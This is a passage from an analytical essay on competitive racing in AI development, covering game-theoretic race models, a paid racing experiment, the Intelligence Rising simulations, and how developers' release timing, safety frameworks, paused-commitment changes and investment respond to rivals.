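years. If both sides build equally fast, *r* and *b* cancel out and the lead is simply *d*, the time that the cheating went unnoticed. For a battleship that was a year or two at most. For Biopreparat it was about sixteen years, but the American renunciation survived because a lead in germ weapons was worth little against a nuclear power. A state can afford to give up a valuable weapon if it would catch a cheat quickly, or one that is easy to hide if a cheat would gain little. A weapon that is both decisive and easy to hide is the hardest to limit.

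Early warning doesn't save an agreement that one side no longer wants. Japan announced two years in advance that it would leave the naval treaty, and nobody stopped it. Katō had preferred the share the treaty gave Japan to an open arms race, but the officers who came after him did not. The nuclear limit has lasted longer partly because a powerful outsider kept making it worthwhile to comply, by protecting states that did and threatening some that wavered.

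Restraint is also easier before many people depend on the technology. When Nixon closed the germ programme, his government reassigned some of the staff and buildings at its main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. Nobody was making a living from human cloning when governments banned it. Restraint may be getting harder for heritable editing, because in 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to research it, and their investors would lose money from a lasting ban.

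## What do models and experiments show about racing?

Each naval treaty and weapons programme happened only once, so nobody can rerun it with one condition changed. Researchers instead vary the conditions in small mathematical games, or pay people to play them. Most of the recent games are about AI developers, but they would also apply to any contest in which most of a large prize goes to whoever finishes first.

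### Two developers and one prize

Suppose that two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides whether to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will do. If they choose the same, each wins half the time. A fast developer beats a careful one 90 percent of the time, but a fast winner causes a disaster with probability *d*, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. On average, a fast developer with a careful rival therefore earns

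0.9 × 100 × (1 − d) = 90(1 − d)

and the careful rival earns 10. Two fast developers earn 50(1 − d) each, and two careful ones earn 50 each.

| Chance of disaster if a fast developer wins | Both careful | Fast, against a careful rival | Careful, against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 72 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 36 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

At *d* = 0.2, each developer earns more by going fast whatever the rival does, getting 72 instead of 50 if the rival does not go fast and 40 instead of 10 if it does. Both therefore go fast and earn 40 each, although they would earn 50 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation people usually have in mind when they say that competition left them no choice.

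The dilemma disappears as the danger *d* grows. Being fast is no longer the better response to a careful rival once 90(1 − *d*) falls below 50, at *d* = 4/9 (about 0.44). It is no longer the better response to a fast rival once 50(1 − *d*) falls below 10, at *d* = 0.8. Between these values, each developer does best by matching its rival, so two careful developers have no reason to change, and neither do two fast ones. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Above 0.8, each developer does best by being careful, whatever its rival does.

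In that middle range, the outcome depends on how likely each developer thinks the other is to be careful. At *d* = 0.5, a developer should be careful only if it thinks the rival is at least 75 percent likely to be careful too. At 0.6 the figure is 42 percent, and at 0.7 it is 18 percent. Two developers who both want to be careful may still race if each underestimates the other's willingness to be careful.

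### When the disaster is worse than losing

Developers might lose far more in a disaster than the winner would gain from the prize. If each lost 1,000, ten times the prize, the two thresholds would fall to about 4 percent and 27 percent. At a 10 percent risk, two developers who trusted each other would both be careful, but each would still go fast against a fast rival.

The second threshold stays fairly high because few disasters are prevented when only one developer is careful. The fast rival still wins nine times in ten and exposes both to the same risk. If the rival always won, the shared loss would be the same whatever the careful developer did, so it wouldn't affect that developer's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the race to artificial general intelligence on this effect and concludes that fear of coming second will dominate both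 sides' decisions. That follows if each side assumes the other is racing, but it doesn't show that two careful developers would start to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, is more hopeful. In its model, the race turns into a stag hunt once the risk of disaster passes a threshold, which depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good it would be to win. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Two governments that believed the risk was above the threshold could agree to stop, and neither would gain by cheating, so the difficulty would be verifying that the other had stopped. One reader replied that a leader who expects advanced AI to save him from ageing may value winning much more than the essay assumes, which would raise the risk at which he prefers to stop.

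*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can be ahead, as is usual among real rivals, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. The model can produce four situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, one where both states willingly stop, and one where the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly even. Pausing is more attractive when the states doubt that anyone can build the technology, because racing may gain them nothing.

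The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its mathematics supports the claim that a pause serves a state's own interest if its leaders are afraid enough of losing control of the technology, but nobody has measured how afraid they are.

### Skill, caution and enmity

Developers can also choose how careful to be, which the two-way choice leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than taking risks, because dropping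 every precaution adds only one point to the score.

Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

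s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

with full safety as the upper limit. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, and a greater role for skill means more. The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

| | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
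| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

The risk rises from left to right, so the race is more dangerous when the teams know more. In the first row, two ignorant teams take full precautions, because cutting safety would on average lose them more than they gained. Once each team knows its own capability, a weak team sees that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. A leader who is ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by being less safe than the leader. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions, as it would have done without knowing anyone's capability.

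However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the risk of disaster if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

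This result is consistent with the stag hunt, where rivals need to know more about each other, because the two games involve different information. Armstrong and his co-authors hid the teams' capabilities, while partners in a stag hunt need to see each other's precautions. An inspector who could confirm that a rival was taking precautions, without revealing how close it was to winning, would help in both games. Armstrong and his colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since anyone who sees how carefully a team tests its product will learn something about the product.

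In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the industry's resources over more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk. A bigger market can also draw firms into a race that they expect to leave them worse off, because above a critical market size they race even when the technology has a negative expected value.

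### Teams that copy the winners

In all these games the players calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads by imitation and no team has to calculate, much as in Alchian's and Winter's accounts of firms. In its model, a hundred teams race in pairs. A careful team gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. A careless team gives up nothing and moves at speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy others that have higher payoffs.

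When the prize is large and close, the smaller gains along the way hardly matter. A team in a careful pair earns half the prize. A team in a careless pair also gets half, but gets it *s* times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. Careful pairs therefore do better if

1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s

Whether careful behaviour spreads is a different matter, because a careless team takes the whole prize when it meets a careful one. In terms of half the prize, a careful team gets 1 from meeting a careful team and nothing from meeting a careless one, while a careless team gets 2s(1 − p) and s(1 − p). If each kind of team is equally likely to meet either kind, careful behaviour has the advantage only if

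1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For a careless team that moves at speed 1.5, the two thresholds for the chance of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams become careful without being told to, so regulation adds nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.78, carelessness spreads even though all teams would be better off careful, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, carelessness also spreads, but forcing teams to be careful would do harm because setbacks are too rare to outweigh the benefit of speed.

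That last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and his co-authors averaged the teams' earnings and found that sharing the setback among the racers left the short-race results unchanged. They did not count harm to people outside the race. If each setback harmed the public by as much as a careful team earns, the lower threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.2. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 0.04. A regulator that protected only the industry would therefore leave careless teams alone in many cases where the public would want it to step in.

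When the prize is distant, the gains from each round matter more and careful teams usually spread. In one range of risks, teams become more careful than is good for the group, so a regulator should encourage some risk-taking. In a short race, adding competitors makes it more likely that at least one team is careless and wins, so regulation is needed over a wider range of risks.

A regulator has to know which of these situations it is in, but early in a technology's life nobody has good figures for the risk. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues looked for rules that would do little harm if the regulator guessed wrong. In their model, careful teams could slow down careless ones, for example by reporting them to the authorities, but doing so also slowed the careful teams. Severe punishment made careful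 behaviour spread throughout the range where it was needed, but punishment could also hold back useful work. Letting careful teams speed each other up, by sharing staff or knowledge, avoided that problem in several cases. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), later work found that punishing only teams that had voluntarily promised to be safe also avoided it.

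### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a game of this kind on people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more per round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

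The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe |
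|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64.0 percent | 59 | 61 |
| 60 percent | 105 | 55.8 percent | 59 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56.4 percent | 59 | 7 |

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they raced. But the two groups behaved almost identically, and people's choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

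One possible reason is that both groups were in a stag hunt, where the best choice depends on what the rival does. If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, Unsafe would be the better choice whatever the rival did when the maximum risk was below about 52 percent, and Safe would be better whatever the rival did when it was above about 92 percent. The two groups' maximum risks, 60 and 90 percent, lie between these thresholds. At 90 percent, more than half of the choices were Unsafe, even though two players who were always Safe could expect to earn almost nine times as much as two who were always Unsafe.

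The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. That group played Unsafe more often, as their revised model predicted, but the evidence for an effect of risk is weak. The researchers ran the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age and other differences.

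### Rivals' moves and falling behind

After the data failed to support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one of their simpler analyses, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The association was much smaller, and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, in the analysis they had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. Some of the association may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

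The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often. This result was significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not without that control (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead tending to keep taking risks.

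Winners played Unsafe more often on average than losers. The rules guarantee this within each pair, because Unsafe moves a player further and both play the same number of rounds. A player who is behind must have chosen Unsafe less often so far, so cautious people tend to fall behind, which could hide some of the pressure they feel to catch up. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to start ahead or behind.

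The experiment also does not show that competition caused the risk-taking. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one, and Unsafe paid more in each round even without the prize. The stakes were a few pounds, and participants could avoid the risk by staying slightly behind, because it fell only on the winner. Putting the risk only on the winner may be realistic for a faulty product, which mainly hurts the firm that sells it, but not for a disaster that harms everyone. The experiment does suggest that a higher personal risk may not be enough to slow people down once they are in a race.

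### Presidents and chief executives for a day

Role-playing exercises give players far more than two choices. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the US and Chinese governments and as technology companies, all trying to develop very powerful AI. They can negotiate, spy, buy computing power and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

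In the simulations, companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies tended to side with their own country. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc did pull ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. A mathematical model in which the loser simply accepts a smaller payoff omits that danger.

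Players sometimes agreed to slow down, mostly because a government imposed the agreement or took companies over. Even then, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

These findings come from what the three lead facilitators recalled in a structured interview, not from a count of what happened in each game. The organisers designed the exercise to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The exercise is better evidence about what happens to agreements after players make them, because the rules didn't determine that.

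### What the players could not do

Most of these games leave out things that real rivals can do. For example, the instructions for the online experiment gave participants no way to talk. In the two-developer game, talking could be enough to make both developers careful at *d* = 0.6, since each wants to be careful if the other will be. At *d* = 0.2, a promise alone would achieve nothing, because each would gain by breaking it.

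Reputation can make such a promise credible if the developers expect to meet again. Suppose they compete for one prize after another, and a developer caught going fast will face a fast rival in every later race. At *d* = 0.2, going fast earns the developer 72 instead of 50 once, a gain of 22, but both developers then earn 40 instead of 50 in each later race, a loss of 10. Being careful is the better choice if the chance of another race is at least 69 percent each time. But if the first prize is so large that it ends the competition, there is no later race in which to punish a developer for going fast. Han and colleagues accordingly found that adding teams that copy their rival's last move did not make short races safer.

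People outside the race make no choices in any of the mathematical games. In the two-developer game, their losses could be a thousand times the prize without changing either developer's choice. An agreement between the developers might not protect outsiders either. If going fast together raised the value of the prize from 100 to 130, the two would jointly prefer speed whenever *d* was below 0.23, however much a disaster harmed everyone else.

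A law could make the developers take that harm into account. Making them pay after a disaster may not work, because they would have nothing left to pay with. A fine for going fast, whether or not a disaster follows, avoids that problem. At *d* = 0.2 with the original prize, a fine of more than 22 would make it worthwhile to be careful against a careful rival, and one of more than 30 would make it worthwhile whatever the rival did. These figures assume the regulator catches every fast developer. If it caught only one in three, the larger fine would have to exceed 90, nearly the whole prize.

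## Which decisions has competition made for AI developers?

In the games, a developer could only choose between being careful and being fast. Companies that build advanced AI also decide whether to enter the race, when to release a product, what safety rules to follow and how much to spend. Their executives have cited rivals to explain all four decisions. As with the battery company, this can mean that the alternative was impossible, that it would have ruined the company or caused it a smaller loss, or only that the executives believed one of these things.

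### Starting a company to build something dangerous

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of a start-up investment firm, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others launched OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

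In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic for a similar reason. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

Neither group faced ruin or even a loss, because neither had a company yet. They claimed that staying out could not prevent dangerous AI. That was plausible in 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, the leading laboratory of the time. But it doesn't follow that one more competitor would make the outcome safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. OpenAI saw this risk too, and promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and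 help it.

Dafoe made a comparable choice when he left an academic institute for DeepMind in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room, and that he wanted to advise DeepMind's founders because he thought they were safety-conscious and wise. This is a little awkward for his theory, since the more tightly competition constrains developers, the less their character matters. He could answer that competition sets the general direction but leaves room for judgement in a crisis. Either way, he and the founders of both companies entered the field because they expected to make a difference, not because competition forced them to.

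### When to release

Google announced a conversational AI model called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't offer it to the public as a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told a staff meeting in December that the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up, because a mistake would do more damage to its reputation.

Google remained cautious for about two more months. On 6 February 2023 it announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented its own. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March. According to Bloomberg, one employee who had tested Bard called it a pathological liar, and another begged colleagues not to launch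 it.

Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, so waiting another six months would not have ruined it. Its managers feared losing search advertising. Search revenue grew in both 2023 and 2024, but Google had responded by then, so we can't tell how much a delay would have cost.

Three years later, OpenAI felt the pressure. Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red". In a memo reported by several news outlets, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date. Competition clearly changed the order of OpenAI's projects, but it is less clear that it changed how carefully the company tested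 them. In a more worrying Financial Times report from April 2025, testers said that OpenAI was giving them days to look for dangers in a new model, compared with months for GPT-4.

Developers have also delayed releases while rivals went ahead. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a publicly downloadable model because it wanted more safety tests and couldn't recall the files once they were out. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong downloadable model the same day. OpenAI released its model less than four weeks later, and the delay did no obvious harm to its business.

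Anthropic gave up more by waiting. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for research and did not release it to the public until March 2023. By then, ChatGPT had greatly narrowed the gap between Claude and what people could already use. Anthropic lost the chance to release the first popular chatbot, but it still became one of the leading *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Delays of weeks, or even most of a year, have therefore set companies back without ruining them, at least when they had patient investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone further, pausing some of their work starting in July 2026.

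### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they will test for and which protections they will then put in place. Three of these frameworks mention competitors.

| Policy | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Race ahead so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
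| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its own protections, while urging the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements, on certain conditions |
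| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be close behind, with weak protections | Continue without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry |

Google DeepMind's framework came from the team Dafoe leads. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some protections do little for society unless every developer has them. If only one company guards its model against thieves, for example, they can steal an equally capable model from another.

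OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision.

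The last condition only requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the least careful developer. Suppose we scored safeguards from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's were at 8. If a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4. If another then released one with safeguards of 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

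OpenAI wrote the clause before its rules restricted it much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stated that the company's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. The company was therefore adapting in advance to competitive pressure it expected.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than the others. It described its original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Most people took this to mean that it would pause if it lacked those protections. The February 2026 version no longer contains that promise.

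Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that he saw little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

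Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and its own difficulty in measuring danger. The policy set thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and relied on tests to show when a model had crossed one. Once Claude could pass most of the quick tests, Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty left Anthropic poorly placed to persuade its rivals to stop.

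In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which include stronger security against theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports that it managed this alone and at a reasonable cost, so competition had not stopped it from being careful up to that point. The next levels might require protecting its models from the most capable spy agencies, which the research institute RAND considers impossible at present, even for a company willing to pay.

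That impossibility is technical and would exist even without rivals. A company that can't protect a dangerous model could still decide not to build it, but competition affects that decision. Anthropic argues that not building the model wouldn't make the world safer, because others would build one. On the scale from the battery example, better security is impossible for now, while a pause is possible but, in Anthropic's view, pointless and costly.

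*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety commitments. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disagree in part. They point out that the exception in the earlier versions always made the promise conditional, although Anthropic did little to correct people who thought it binding. They add that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a very expensive response.

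Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic is obliged by its own reasoning to push harder for regulation than it has.

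The new policy does commit Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest.

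In stag hunt terms, this is a promise to be careful if the others are. It can work well between two developers who can check on each other, but it is fragile with six, because a single developer that is careless or keeps its precautions secret releases Anthropic from the second commitment.

Anthropic has since clarified, in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where neither commitment applies. It no longer promises to pause in those cases, but the policy is hard to read as a claim that Anthropic has no choice.

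### The fear of spending too little

In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought investing too little was the higher risk. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. Much of this pays for data centres and chips.

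These executives are comparing two losses. Suppose a firm can spend an extra $100 billion on data centres. If the demand for AI disappoints, it loses 60 of that, since it can use some of the equipment for other things. If the demand arrives and the firm has not built, it loses 240 in profits. Building is the better bet if the chance of success *p* satisfies

240p > 60(1 − p), or p > 0.2

The firm should therefore build even if it thinks failure is three times as likely as success. But most of the 240 would go to the other firms that did build. If every firm halved its spending, each could keep its place, as the naval powers kept their ratio with fewer battleships. Navies could agree to this by treaty, but companies that agreed to limit their investment would probably break competition law.

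Apple did not join the four big spenders. It spent about $13 billion on capital in its 2025 financial year, and in January 2026 it announced that it would base its own AI models on Google's Gemini. It remained one of the most profitable companies in the world. Apple mainly sells devices, so it has less to fear from AI than a company that depends on search advertising or rents out computers. Still, its example suggests that a rich company that chooses not to build its own AI can buy it from another company. Holding back would probably have hurt the four big spenders, perhaps badly, without ruining them.

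OpenAI is closer to financial ruin. In November 2025 Altman put its data centre commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and it expected annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion by the end of that year. A company in that position can't slow down for long without frightening the investors and suppliers it depends on. Competition may explain why OpenAI wanted so much computing power, but OpenAI itself decided how much to commit, mostly in 2025, and the size of those commitments later made slowing down so dangerous.

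### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds from September to November 2025 in which the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states in a race release unsafe systems to gain an advantage.

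Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 7 percent if they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was one of the largest falls among the 24 risks.

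A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial damage. Those are very different events, and $100 billion is much less than four companies planned to invest in one year. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and people who specialise in a danger may overestimate it. When all the panellists chose their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

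The study is about how much harm a race might do, so it doesn't show whether any particular company could have acted differently. The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent suggests that the experts don't think the pressure is irresistible. However, they were free to imagine what the practical efforts would be, and many may have imagined laws that bind every developer. Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action is enough, because a developer that slows down bears all the losses while the benefit goes to society at large.

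### If we don't, someone else will

The argument that someone else will do it anyway appears in two of the four decisions, entering the race and setting safety rules. Altman made it about Google when he proposed what became OpenAI, and Anthropic used it to justify its founding and to explain why it dropped its promise. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that if he refuses, someone else will take the job.

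His defence combines a causal claim, that the weapons will be just as deadly and arrive just as soon without him, with a moral claim, that it can't be wrong to do something that makes no difference. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. Glover discusses the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who held that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. A person who thinks like that would refuse the job even if someone else were ready to take it. Glover was more inclined to judge actions by their results, so he didn't think such a refusal was always right. But he thought people too readily use the excuse that their actions make no difference, because they forget side effects such as the example they set.

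He also showed how the moral claim can go wrong when many people rely on it. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one bowl of beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit has taken, yet they all go just as hungry. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk has the same weakness, because increases too small to matter individually could add up across several developers.

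### Seven weeks

If the front-runner quit and nothing else changed, the frontier would be delayed by at most the company's *lead*, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. This is because the rival would still reach each new level when it would have anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median spell at the top lasted about seven weeks. If the lead were that long, the front-runner's departure would delay the frontier by seven weeks at most.

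The delay may be even shorter on average. Suppose three companies take turns releasing the best model so far, each seven weeks after the previous one. If one company quits, the advances it would have made arrive seven weeks later, with the next company's model. The other two-thirds of advances arrive on time, so the average delay is a little over two weeks.

How long a model ranks first is an imperfect measure of its developer's lead. A model can lose first place to a better one from the same company, in which case rivals may be more than seven weeks behind, or to a rival's model that scores very slightly higher. Released models also may not match what companies have in the laboratory. Even so, it seems unlikely that any one developer could have delayed the frontier by years in 2026 just by stopping. With a seven-week lead, Anthropic's commitment to delay while it is ahead would allow only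 about seven weeks of extra work on safety.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, but staff would probably move to rivals. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Investors' money and computer chips could move as well. If the added staff, money and chips made the next company work 10 percent faster, it would make up a seven-week delay in 70 weeks. After that, AI would be further ahead than if the front-runner had stayed.

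Rivals might also slow down, because they would have nobody to catch, no successful product to copy, and less competitive danger to warn their boards about. If they worked 10 percent more slowly, the delay would grow from seven weeks to about twelve after one year and seventeen after two. It could grow further if the departure alarmed governments enough to restrain everyone. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger for the same reason.

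Google's behaviour is evidence that rivals react to each other. It kept its conversational model from the public for a year and a half, then announced a chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited much longer. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from building advanced AI first, but their company also made Google hurry. Few organisations were trying to build such systems in 2015, so the founders were probably much harder to replace then than any developer is now. Several developers can now build these systems, partly because people acted on the belief that someone else would.

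Glover's scientist claims that he makes no difference. A developer that says it is more careful than whoever would take its place claims instead that others would build powerful AI anyway, but less safely. As some evidence for this, Anthropic reports that other companies adopted policies like its own within months and that some later built similar filters against biological weapons, though it is judging its own influence. The argument also weakens as the developer lets its protections fall towards those of its rivals, because it then matters less which of them is in front.

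## How do national-security aims narrow the choices of AI firms?

A developer that wants to hold back also has to reckon with its government, which, unlike a rival company, can ban a sale, cancel a contract or order a supplier to deliver. Governments usually justify these actions by citing competition with a rival country.

### Two routes to power

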